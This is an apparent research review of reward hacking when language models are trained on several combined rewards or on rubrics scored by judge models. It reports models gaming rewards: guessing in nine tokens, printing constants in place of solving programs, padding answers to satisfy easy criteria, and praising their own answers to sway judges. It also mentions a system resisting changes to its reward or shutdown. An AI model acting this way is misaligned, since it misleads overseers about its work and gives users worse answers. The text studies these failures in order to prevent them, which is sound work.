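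A different auxiliary reward, given for any final answer below zero, produced a similar pattern. This reward imitates a faulty checker, since only about 5 per cent of the problems have negative answers. On Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model, auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 all led to nearly 100 per cent negative answers, though lower weights delayed the shift. With a weight of 0.1, however, Qwen3-4B scored 0.616, close to the 0.634 from training on correctness alone, and gave no more negative answers than usual.

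A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation. In the three-action model, it favours the primary action whenever the ratio of the auxiliary weight to the primary weight is below *ρ*, a condition that is much easier to meet on hard problems. But Li and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO only with equal weights, where it collapsed like the rest, so their experiments don't show what would happen if the division were dropped and the auxiliary weight were also lowered.

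Other general remedies did no better. A weak penalty for drifting from the original model did not prevent the collapse, and a strong one stopped the model from learning much. Dropping the auxiliary reward at random from half the groups failed in three of the four tests on the two smaller Qwen models, which fits the earlier argument about random weights.

### Constraints and separate scales

In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues proposed using constraints, which replace a fixed weight with a target, for systems trained on several rewards. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), the method first looks for a "proxy point", the score beyond which raising the proxy brings no further real improvement. Training then raises the reward to that point and holds it there with a constraint.

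Li and colleagues adapted the idea by requiring at least half of the answers to be short. The weight on brevity rises while the share of short answers is below half and falls while it is above. Once most answers were short, the weight dropped to zero within about 20 steps, and training continued on correctness alone. The model still ended with nine-token answers. It had probably stopped writing out solutions by the time the weight reached zero, and GRPO can only reinforce answers the model produces.

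This result is a reason for caution about adding a target for the secondary quality, but it isn't a full test of Moskovitz and colleagues' method. Li and colleagues' version sets a minimum share of short answers but doesn't bring the share back down if it rises too far. They also didn't try a constraint that protects accuracy, such as rewarding brevity only while the model solves at least 60 per cent of the problems.

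Scaling each reward separately addresses a different problem, which is that a reward ranging from 0 to 100 will dominate one ranging from 0 to 1 when the two are added. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation within the group before adding them prevents this. *Two is better than one* (2026) trained a small model on two signals, one based on clusters of similar answers and their format, the other on the model's certainty. With separate scales, accuracy on school maths problems peaked at 73 per cent and stayed near there. With a plain sum, accuracy peaked early and drifted down.

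*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports a similar success in image generation. Training on either faithfulness to the prompt or a model of human preferences alone made the other score worse. Training on both, with separate scales, raised faithfulness by 10.5 per cent and the preference score by 3.5 per cent. Faithfulness improved more than when it was the only reward. However, the scores came from the same measures the system was trained to raise, so they wouldn't reveal whether it had learned to raise both without making better images.

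Scaling the two rewards separately didn't help in Li and colleagues' maths tests. Both rewards were already either 0 or 1, and the problem was that one was much easier to earn. Theorem 1 doesn't cover separate scaling, and in the three-action model its success depends on compatibility. With *ρ* = 0.9 and a start that favours working things out, training with separate scales ends in guessing when *η* is 0.1 but keeps the primary action when *η* is 0.2.

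### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

Few developers want short answers regardless of whether they are right. They want correct answers to be short, and a weighted sum can't express that because it also pays for short wrong ones. Li and colleagues' remedy, which they call Trust-Anchored Gating, makes the auxiliary reward conditional on the primary one:

reward = *P*(1 + *λA*)/(1 + *λ*),

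where *P* is 1 for a correct answer, *A* is 1 for a short one, and *λ* sets how much brevity matters. With *λ* = 1, a short correct answer earns 1, a long correct answer earns 0.5, and any wrong answer earns nothing. In the three-action model, they prove that GRPO then always settles on the primary action, as long as *ρ* is above zero and *η* below 1.

On Qwen3-4B, this rule produced answers 44 per cent shorter than those from training on correctness alone, and pass@4 fell only from 0.634 to 0.581. The rule nearly tripled the share of answers that were both correct and short, to 33 per cent. The choice of *λ* mattered little. On the smaller Qwen model, values from 0.25 to 4 gave single-attempt accuracy between 25 and 28 per cent, against 31 per cent for correctness alone and 12 per cent for the average.

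The reward of 0.5 for a long correct answer seems to be important. Taking the lower of the two rewards also gives no reward for short wrong answers, but it gives none for long correct ones either, so the model gets no credit for learning to solve a problem before it learns to be brief. Although this method rewarded only answers that were both correct and short, they made up about 21 per cent of answers at the end of that run, compared with 33 per cent under the conditional rule.

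Even with conditional credit, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on single attempts fell from 50 to 44 per cent. The two Llama models fell further, from 77 per cent to 66 and 63. On the smaller Qwen model, the share of answers that were short and wrong rose from about 7 to 39 per cent, although such answers earned nothing. The model had apparently learned to be brief on the problems it could solve and did the same on the others. It would have got most of those wrong anyway, but the short answers leave out working that might have shown the user the mistake.

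To use the method, developers must also identify the primary reward. Li and colleagues train a copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps and choose the reward that changes the model's behaviour least. They reason that a shortcut usually looks unlike anything the original model would write. This procedure picked correctness in every test, though a developer who adds a brevity reward already knows which one matters more. Choosing would be harder for a developer who wants an assistant to be both helpful and honest, because neither goal is clearly secondary. Li and colleagues leave multiple primary rewards to future work and acknowledge that a reward that changes the model little may still be bad.

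When the primary reward allows partial credit, the developer also has to decide how correct an answer must be before brevity is rewarded. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compared multiplying the task reward by a brevity factor with rewarding brevity only above a fixed task score. The two methods are equivalent when answers can only be right or wrong. With a continuous task reward, the fixed thresholds led to lower task scores and overly short answers, while multiplication matched the task score of ordinary GRPO and still reduced length.

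### Faster programs

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on programming problems. The primary reward required a program to pass every test, and the auxiliary reward required it to run in under 60 milliseconds. Fast correct programs existed, so the two goals were compatible on at least some problems.

Training Qwen3-4B on correctness alone gave a pass@4 of 0.593 and an average running time of 486 milliseconds. Training on the average of the correctness and speed rewards cut the time to 63 milliseconds, but pass@4 fell to 0.350, below the untrained model's 0.459. Some of the programs printed a constant without reading their input. Rewarding speed only when the program was correct kept pass@4 at 0.595 and cut the time to 434 milliseconds, a much smaller reduction than in the maths test.

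The average looks less harmful if the developer cares only about programs that are both correct and faster than a human-written solution. It produced such programs 20 per cent of the time, more than correctness alone (16 per cent) and slightly less than the conditional rule (22 per cent). But on the smaller Qwen model, the average produced fewer of them than correctness alone.

A stricter version rewarded programs that finished in under 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do. When this reward was averaged with the correctness reward, the smaller model solved none of the 185 test problems. Under the conditional rule, it did as well as when it was trained on correctness alone. This shows that the rule can neutralise a useless auxiliary reward. But every auxiliary reward in the study was artificial, with a sharp threshold that Li and colleagues chose, and a developer's actual reward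 for brevity or speed might rise more gradually.

### A search agent with five rewards

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a similar failure with rewards he designed to train a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. Rewarding correctness alone had stopped producing gains, and the model often answered from memory instead of searching. So he added a reward for basing answers on the retrieved text, and penalties for searching too often, repeating searches and writing invalid search commands.

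He then added up the five parts. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, and roughly 88 per cent of answers appeared to rest on the retrieved text. But the share that exactly matched the reference answer had fallen from 26.8 per cent at step 500 to 19.9 per cent. Verma dates the split between reward and accuracy to around step 1,302, when the run collapsed into very long, truncated answers, but it appears earlier in his own figures. With the length limit doubled, the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

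His remedy was also to make the extra rewards depend on correctness. He measured correctness by F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how much the answer's words overlap with the reference, and multiplied the other four parts by a factor that rises with it. The factor is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 at an F1 of 1. An answer that is nearly right therefore gets some credit for good searching. But the factor also cancels the penalties when the answer is completely wrong, which removes the incentive to limit searches on questions the model is likely to fail.

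The evidence for this remedy is weaker than it first appears. In a later comparison, the plain sum did worse than the conditional version but didn't collapse, so other changes to the training must have helped too. In two evaluations of Verma's best model, each with 500 questions per dataset, average accuracy was 30.8 and 23.1 per cent, and he hasn't resolved the difference.

The comparison also gives a reason to keep auxiliary rewards. When Verma trained the model on correctness alone, it made many useless searches and the training run collapsed. He thinks several different rewards help because they rarely all stop giving a useful signal at once. That is plausible, but the penalty for excessive searching could explain much of the benefit by itself.

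### A second reward that delayed gaming

A second reward can also reduce gaming of the first. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, trained image generators on GenEval, a test of whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right arrangement. The models learned to draw the objects and leave out the background, which GenEval doesn't check. When the researchers added a reward from a model of human preferences, the image generators still drew the right objects but in fuller scenes.

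The second reward is like the clean quality measure in the factory example, since it covers something that the first measure left out. Liang and colleagues say it made the shortcuts less severe and delayed them, but that they could still dominate if training went on long enough. They recommend stopping training early. A penalty for drifting from the original model only slowed the process, as models with and without it showed similar shortcuts once they reached similar scores.

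They demonstrate the improvement with sample pictures and don't measure how often the shortcuts occur. Unlike GRPO, their training method uses a second network to estimate each expected reward separately at each stage of drawing. The result therefore doesn't contradict that of Li and colleagues, whose auxiliary rewards were easy to earn without doing the task. An empty background probably scores poorly on human preferences, and a beautiful picture of the wrong objects probably scores poorly on GenEval, so it is harder to satisfy one reward by neglecting the other.

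### Several reward models for the same quality

Developers can also add reward models that all score the same quality, in the hope that if one overrates an answer, the others won't. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested such groups, called ensembles, with a much larger "gold" reward model standing in for human judgement. The gold scores showed when a policy was still raising its training score without improving.

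Eisenstein and colleagues state their main result in the title of their 2024 paper, *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*. Li and colleagues attribute the remaining problem to systematic errors that the reward models share. An answer that exploits a shared error scores well with all of the models, so combining their scores does not correct it.

The 2026 experiments show a limit that would remain even if the errors were independent. In the brevity test, the checks on correctness and length were both simple and accurate, so a second copy of either would have given the same scores and left the incentive to guess unchanged. The right way to combine scores also depends on what they measure. Taking the lowest score is a sensible precaution when several reward models judge the same quality, because an answer then has to score well with all of them.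 But when Li and colleagues took the lower of the correctness and brevity scores, the model learned to guess in nine tokens.

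## Rubrics: rewarding a long list of criteria

Training with only two rewards made a language model stop working out maths problems. Developers now also train models on rubrics with dozens of criteria, because many questions have no single correct answer that a program could check. For example, a reply to someone with chest pain should be accurate and complete, and put the urgent advice first. A rubric lists such requirements, and a judge, usually another language model, decides whether the reply meets each one.

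### From criteria to one reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward as

*R* = [Σ *w*ᵢ*g*ᵢ (things to include) + Σ |*w*ᵢ|(1 − *g*ᵢ) (faults to avoid)] / Σ |*w*ᵢ|,

where *g*ᵢ is 1 if the judge decides that criterion *i* holds and 0 if it doesn't. The weight *w*ᵢ is negative for a fault, so an answer earns credit by avoiding it. The reward always lies between 0 and 1.

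In an invented example, a man writes that his chest has hurt for an hour and asks what to do. One answer only tells him to call an ambulance. Another gives him a page of general information but never mentions an ambulance.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance | 5 | yes | no |
| Tells him to drive himself to hospital | −3 | no | no |
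| Lists other warning signs | 2 | no | yes |
| Explains possible causes | 2 | no | yes |
| Describes the tests a hospital may run | 2 | no | yes |
| Recommends exercise and a healthy diet | 1 | no | yes |
| Reward | | 8/15 = 0.53 | 10/15 = 0.67 |

The long answer earns more, although it doesn't tell the man to call an ambulance, the one thing he needs to know. The ambulance criterion has the largest weight, but the four easy criteria together outweigh it, with a total of 7. An answer that met every criterion would get the maximum score of 1, so the rubric still ranks the best answer first. But a model in training may not find that answer, because recognising an emergency takes medical judgement, whereas the model can write a paragraph about diet for any patient. The designer could raise the weight of the ambulance criterion above 7, but would have to raise it again as the list grew.

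*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), whose method many later papers use, recommends weighting factual correctness more heavily than style. It also recommends negative criteria, which it calls pitfalls, for frequent or high-risk errors.

### When the judge is wrong

A model can earn undeserved credit because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the criteria leave something out. Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI designed their experiments to separate these two causes.

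The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 12,500 medical questions and 19,800 science questions. They ran the training twice in each field, changing only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. As a check, three frontier models from different companies then applied the same rubrics to the same answers.

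Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria the judge had just started to credit. With the weak judge, the share that all three checkers rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science. These figures are conservative, because a credit counted as deserved if even one checker approved it. Repeating the weak-judge medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters produced a similar rise.

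This was hard to predict from the weak judge's errors on the untrained model's medical answers, where it wrongly credited only 10.3 per cent of all criteria. But training reinforces whatever the judge wrongly credits, so errors that are rare at first can become common.

Many of the errors involved criteria with several parts. If a criterion asks for a drug's dose and side effects, the judge may accept an answer that gives only the dose. The judges also credited claims that an answer only implied, and passages on the right topic that never made the required point. These three kinds of error were about equally common among 53,447 undeserved credits. The weak judge made roughly seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. This suggests that the model mostly exploited the same weaknesses more often rather than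 finding new ones.

Scores on HealthBench, a test of medical advice with criteria written by physicians, confirmed that the model was getting worse. With the weak judge, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still rising at the end.

A developer who can't afford three frontier models as checkers may be able to spot the turning point another way. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how probable those answers were under the model with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. It tracked the checkers' scores closely in all four runs, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and came closest to zero within 100 steps of their peak. The weak judge's score kept rising almost to the end,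 so it gave no signal to stop.

### When the rubric leaves something out

Part of the problem remained even with a better judge. After the medical run with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three frontier models to compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. The frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4 per cent when they were not.

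They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. The strong judge was still better than the weak one, with less than half the loss of overall quality. Even in science, where the strong judge did best, evaluators without the rubric preferred the trained model only 37.6 per cent of the time.

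Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in what the rubrics contain. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 questions, about 26 per question. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, made up 90.2 per cent of the weight. Criteria for avoiding something or getting facts right made up 8.6 per cent. This is partly because inclusions are easier to list. A doctor can write down ten facts that a good answer should mention, but not every way an answer could mislead or ramble.

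During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of the others fell from 51.6 to 49.6. With the weights above, the gain adds about 13 points to the reward and the loss subtracts less than 0.2. With equal weights for the two groups, the reward would still have risen by about 6 points, so the weights can't be the whole explanation. Conciseness fell by almost three points out of seven while scores on the "avoid" criteria barely changed, which suggests that few of those criteria checked for padding.

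The answers also grew longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational, because they didn't rebalance the criteria and train again to test whether the imbalance caused the decline. They also trained only once in each configuration because of the cost, so chance could account for some of the differences. But the preference for the untrained model appeared in all four main runs, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

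All of the evaluators were also language models. On individual criteria, they agreed with medical and science experts about as well as human graders agree with one another. That agreement is weaker evidence that their overall preferences without a rubric match people's, because they may rate long answers lower than a worried patient would.

### Criteria that must be met together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal but attributes it to adding up the criterion scores, which lets a model make up for a missed decision by meeting easy criteria, as in the chest pain example.

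The paper first tested this by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming one more relevant item, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Replacing the key advice with a medical term would therefore have raised the reward.

It then trained Qwen3-4B with different ways of combining the criteria and scored the resulting models on HealthBench. Coverage measures how well an answer meets the detailed criteria for its case. Appropriateness measures how well it meets separate criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training. One example is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly or buries it.

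| Reward in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups | 36.8 | 35.0 |

In the grouped versions, an answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. In the chest pain example, the designer could put the ambulance criterion and the warning against driving in one group worth 8, and the other four criteria in a second group worth 7. The short answer would still score 8/15, or 0.53, but the long one would drop to 7/15, or 0.47. This resembles rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct, except that no criterion has to be the primary one.

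Grouping also changes how much the model gains from improving on each criterion. Suppose a group contains two easy criteria that the model meets 90 per cent of the time and a hard one that it meets 20 per cent of the time, and that meeting each is independent of meeting the others. Raising the chance of meeting an easy criterion by *d* raises the chance of earning the group's weight by 0.9 × 0.2 × *d* = 0.18*d*. Raising the chance of meeting the hard one by *d* adds 0.9 × 0.9 × *d* = 0.81*d*, four and a half times as much. In a sum with equal weights, both improvements would be worth the same.

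The experiment partly supports the explanation. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shorter answers and different weights recovered almost none. But strict grouping doesn't seem essential. Letting the judge read the whole list and give one score worked as well as the rewritten groups, and so did partial credit within each group. None of these versions scores each criterion separately and adds up the results. In science, however, where the criteria require actual derivations, a single score or the original wording in groups recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for the rewritten groups.

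Two thirds of the loss remained, and Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation could still account for much of it. The group scores are still added together, so the model can miss one group and earn points from the others. If the second group in the chest pain example were worth 9 points instead of 7, the long answer would again score higher. The scoring also still rewards adding material. Answers from the model trained on rewritten groups averaged 9,800 characters, against 3,000 before training, and two judges without a rubric disagreed on whether the training had improved the model.

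A simpler method did better on these medical measures. A model trained to imitate the sample answers supplied with the training questions scored 66.3 on appropriateness, with about the same coverage as the best of the rewards. However, its score on a separate medical exam fell by 5.7 points.

Weighted sums don't always do harm. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but it rose by 16.0 in creative and other writing. Judges without a rubric also preferred the trained model's writing in nearly every comparison. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* doesn't establish why. Perhaps a model has to work extra material into a story but can just add it to the end of a medical answer.

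### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) leave the rubric unchanged but ignore about 30 or 50 per cent of its criteria, chosen at random, at each training step. They always keep at least three criteria and score all the answers to a question on the same ones so that the comparison stays fair. They hoped to stop the model from relying on a trick that satisfies one criterion at every step. For example, opening each answer with a bulleted summary may satisfy "well organised" whatever the answer contains.

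They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much, scored the models' answers to new questions. The table gives Sonnet's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Medicine, best score | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
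| About 30% dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria helped late in training, especially in science, and at least one of the two settings helped at every model size tested. It also requires no extra resources. But it only slowed the decline. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 with the full rubric. A developer who stopped the full-rubric run at its peak would have had a model 10 points better than the dropout runs' average between steps 400 and 600, but would have needed some way to know when to stop.

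The modest effect fits the earlier argument about random weights, since the long answer to the man with chest pain would still earn more on average. Yang and colleagues show that before rescaling, dropout changes only the overall size of the answers' expected advantages. It also adds noise, which is greatest for answers that owe their advantage to a single criterion. They offer this only as an intuition about why the method works.

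Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria cover clear organisation and each has a 50 per cent chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5 per cent of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block raises that to 50 per cent, and Yang and colleagues report that this improved the stronger judge's scores further. Neither version can reward a quality that isn't in the rubric.

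### Criteria written to stop gaming

A developer who spots a particular trick can add a criterion against it. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Meta, where researchers were training a Llama model to follow complicated instructions. The model had started to write things like "all instructions are followed" in its answers, apparently because this persuaded the judge. The researchers added two criteria to every rubric: the answer had to be free of odd additions, such as long self-evaluations, and its last sentence had to be complete.

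They report that the two criteria fully solved the problem and that the tricks came back without them, but they give examples rather than a count. The model's score on their test rose from 51.4 to 58.1 per cent with the whole method, which also included a specially trained judge, so the figures don't show how much the two criteria contributed.

They gave the model a reward of 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise, which may have helped. Suppose a rubric has ten ordinary criteria and one against self-praise, all weighted equally, and self-praise leads the judge to wrongly mark two of the ten as met. If the scores are added up, self-praise gains 2/11 and loses 1/11, so it still raises the reward. With all-or-nothing scoring, a response with self-praise gets 0 because it fails the eleventh criterion.

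All-or-nothing scoring also gave better results than rewarding the fraction of criteria met, by 58.1 to 53.6 per cent. However, the test favours all-or-nothing scoring because it too counts only answers that meet every criterion. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, treating a medical rubric as a single group gave every answer the same reward in about two thirds of the sampled sets, which provides no training signal for GRPO.

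Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much harm self-praise can do when nothing discourages it. They deliberately created the weakness by adding a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected self-praise in an answer. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without the bonus and 36.1 after training with it. A rule that prevented self-praise might save up to 11 points, but they didn't test one, and an ordinary judge may reward self-praise less than the bonus did.

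Self-praise can also take a long time to appear. When Wang and colleagues trained the model to follow instructions, it took hold only around step 478, whereas a bonus for certain words had an effect by step 116. A developer who left out the rule and saw nothing wrong in a short trial could easily conclude it was unnecessary, like the employers in Jehiel and Newman's model who have never seen anyone cheat.

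Rules of this kind can have side effects. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI used them for Kimi K2, a large model released in July 2025 that learned partly by comparing its own answers. The rules forbade answers from opening with praise for the user or the question, and from explaining why they were good answers. Moonshot acknowledged that its rules might favour answers that sound confident even when the matter is uncertain. "This answer covers everything you asked" and "I may be wrong about the dose" are both remarks about the answer, and a judge instructed to discourage such remarks may penalise the honest warning along with the boast.

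*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closest to measuring how well criteria resist gaming. Each of its rewritten groups of criteria ends with a failure clause, which names a fault that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. Before training, adding a needless high-risk test to an answer lowered the reward by 5.8 points with these clauses and by 1.4 with the original wording, but raised it by 0.3 with the weighted sum. After training, the clauses' effect was much less certain. Appropriateness was 36.8 with them and 34.5 without them, a difference smaller than the ±2.7 reported for the first figure, and coverage was practically the same.

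### Repairing rubrics before training

Instead of waiting for a model to find the weak points in a rubric, a developer can look for them first. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, do this with several language models in turn:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. The judge confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a separate model confirms that the defect is real and harmful.
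3. A repairer revises the rubric.
4. The revision stands if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria have survived.

The process repeats for up to seven rounds and ends early if it stops producing repairs. In one example, the original rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric catches the error about where Paris is.

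To test the rubrics, Yang and colleagues used them to pick the better answer in pairs whose ranking was already known. Across nine sets of questions, average accuracy rose from 70.1 per cent for rubrics that a model wrote in one go to 77.1 per cent for the repaired ones. The best competing method reached 74.0 per cent. On one group of tests, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7, so most of the gain came from better criteria rather than additional ones.

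Accuracy depended on the attacker both writing an actual answer and planting a defect in it. It was 71.7 per cent when the attacker only described possible weaknesses, and 72.8 per cent when it wrote answers that satisfied the rubric but had no planted defect. Asking a model to criticise its own rubric takes much less computation, but the resulting repairs may address faults that no answer would have and may penalise good answers.

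The repaired rubrics also worked better as rewards. Yang and colleagues trained three small models on 2,000 questions and tested them on five measures. The repaired rubrics came first in 13 of the 15 comparisons, though often by a small margin. With Qwen2.5-7B, a competing method won slightly more often on a popular chat test, by 40.0 per cent to 39.6, but the repaired rubrics led by 33.6 to 31.9 when the test corrected for length. This suggests that less of their gain came from longer answers. Yang and colleagues describe this result as indirect evidence against reward hacking, since they didn't track the gap between the training judge and a stronger one during training.

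Repair takes a lot of computation, because every question needs several rounds of calls to language models. If the model that confirms the defects makes a mistake, that mistake can end up in the rubric. Repair also faces the problem Mahmoud and colleagues described: nobody can list every way of being wrong. For example, a criterion that Paris is in Europe doesn't rule out an answer that puts it on the Danube. The attacker tries only a handful of answers to each question, while a model in training tries many more and changes as it learns, so some developers keep adding penalties during training.

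## Penalties written during training as new gaming appears

A developer who keeps correcting the reward can respond to what the system is doing now, instead of trying to predict every trick. Whether this works depends on how soon the developer notices each problem and how accurately each correction targets it.

### Updating an incomplete proxy

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a principal who cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in the reward. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. In the paper's example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about four things: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue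 and engagement, partly because well-being is hard to measure.

The table adds invented starting values and assumes that no attribute can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

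The incomplete proxy helps at first because revenue and engagement start out scarce, while diversity and well-being are plentiful. True utility rises by 4, then falls by almost 6 while the proxy keeps improving.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. (In Wang and Huang's later model, by contrast, unevaluated qualities keep part of their weight.) How much this hurts the principal depends on how low that value is. Suppose that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or makes things worse for the principal. Optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy will then eventually push true utility below any given level, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

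The principal can avoid this loss by changing the proxy as the world changes. In the example, the designers could stop the system when all four attributes reach 5. If they checked a little late and found revenue and engagement at 6 and the other two at 3.7, they could switch the reward to diversity and well-being. The reward would still cover only two attributes at a time, so this is closer to replacing measures than to adding them.

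Improvement is guaranteed only under several conditions. The system must reduce an omitted attribute only to raise a rewarded one. Otherwise, it might destroy the site's diversity for a negligible gain in revenue, and the designers' only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. The system must also change the world slowly compared with how often the designers intervene. The designers must reward the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use, which in this example are the scarce ones. Finally, the system must not stop the designers from changing its reward or switching the system off.

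The model also assumes that at each check the designers can see the state of every attribute, including the well-being they found hard to measure. Repeated correction therefore suits problems that people can recognise once they have happened but would struggle to specify beforehand, and it doesn't help with harm that nobody notices.

A system that could hold the omitted attributes constant would need less supervision. Its gains on the proxy would be real, which is the aim of the side-effect penalties that Krakovna and colleagues studied. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that combining this restraint with regular updates produces the best possible outcome. The designers could first reward revenue and diversity while engagement and well-being stayed fixed, which would bring the first two to 5, and then do the reverse. But keeping a large and partly unknown set of attributes constant is difficult.

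### Learning corrections from comparisons

Developers already revise rewards by trial and error. They train a system, watch what it does, and edit the reward to remove the incentive for behavior they dislike. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) presents a method for automating these edits.

One of their tests involves a simulated motorway where the agent controls a group of self-driving cars. The true objective is good traffic flow and the proxy is average speed. The agent learns to block the slip road, so that other vehicles can't join the motorway and slow the traffic down. The method then compares what this policy does with what a reference policy does, in this case one that imitates a few examples of human driving. Someone who preferred the human-like driving would provide evidence that the proxy had overrated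 blocking the road. After each round of comparisons, the method learns a correction *g* and trains the agent again on

new reward = original proxy + *g*.

The method is designed to change the proxy as little as possible. If the proxy already ranked two examples correctly, the method discourages any correction to either. If the proxy ranked them wrongly, the method favors lowering the reward for the worse one over raising it for the better one. The correction therefore acts much like a penalty for the gaming.

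Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that if repairing the reward leaves the policy unchanged, that policy does at least as well on the true objective as the reference policy. This is because the latest comparisons already included the policy, and the repaired reward agrees with them. If people had preferred the reference policy, the repaired reward would have ranked it higher, and training would have moved away from the current policy.

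The guarantee sets a minimum that may be low if the reference policy is poor, and it doesn't show that the policy will ever stop changing. It also assumes that people compare everything the two policies might do, make no mistakes, and judge each example by how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. A separate theorem limits the total loss during learning, but it covers a version of the method that the experiments did not use.

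Across four simulated tasks, the method did better than its guarantee requires, beating the reference policy every time and matching or outperforming the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch. However, the preferences came from a formula based on the true reward, because collecting enough of them from experts would have cost too much.

Longer training on the repaired reward gave the same or better results in the traffic task and in a task on pandemic restrictions. In a task on giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, it eventually made the results worse. The repaired reward was still a proxy, and in the insulin task the repair was good enough for the original amount of training but not for more.

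### A second model that writes penalties

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, apply continual correction to language models, using another language model to detect the gaming. They start with a reward model trained on human preferences. They argue that such models remain useful because a rubric rewards only what somebody thought to write down, whereas preferences can reflect qualities that people recognise but can't easily list. However, training also pushes the policy toward whatever the reward model overrates.

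Their method, Dynalize, works alongside ordinary training:

1. Every five training steps, a large model called GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent answers, two to each of 16 prompts. It also sees their reward-model scores and which of them scored above average for their prompt.
2. It looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour and writes a penalty for one it finds in answers to at least two prompts. Another check discards penalties that duplicate an existing one, and at most one new penalty joins the list each time.
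3. A smaller model acts as the judge and checks every training answer against the whole list.
4. The method drops a penalty when none of the sampled answers triggers it any longer.

The reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *r*_RM(*x*, *y*) − *λ* Σ *h*ⱼ(*x*, *y*),

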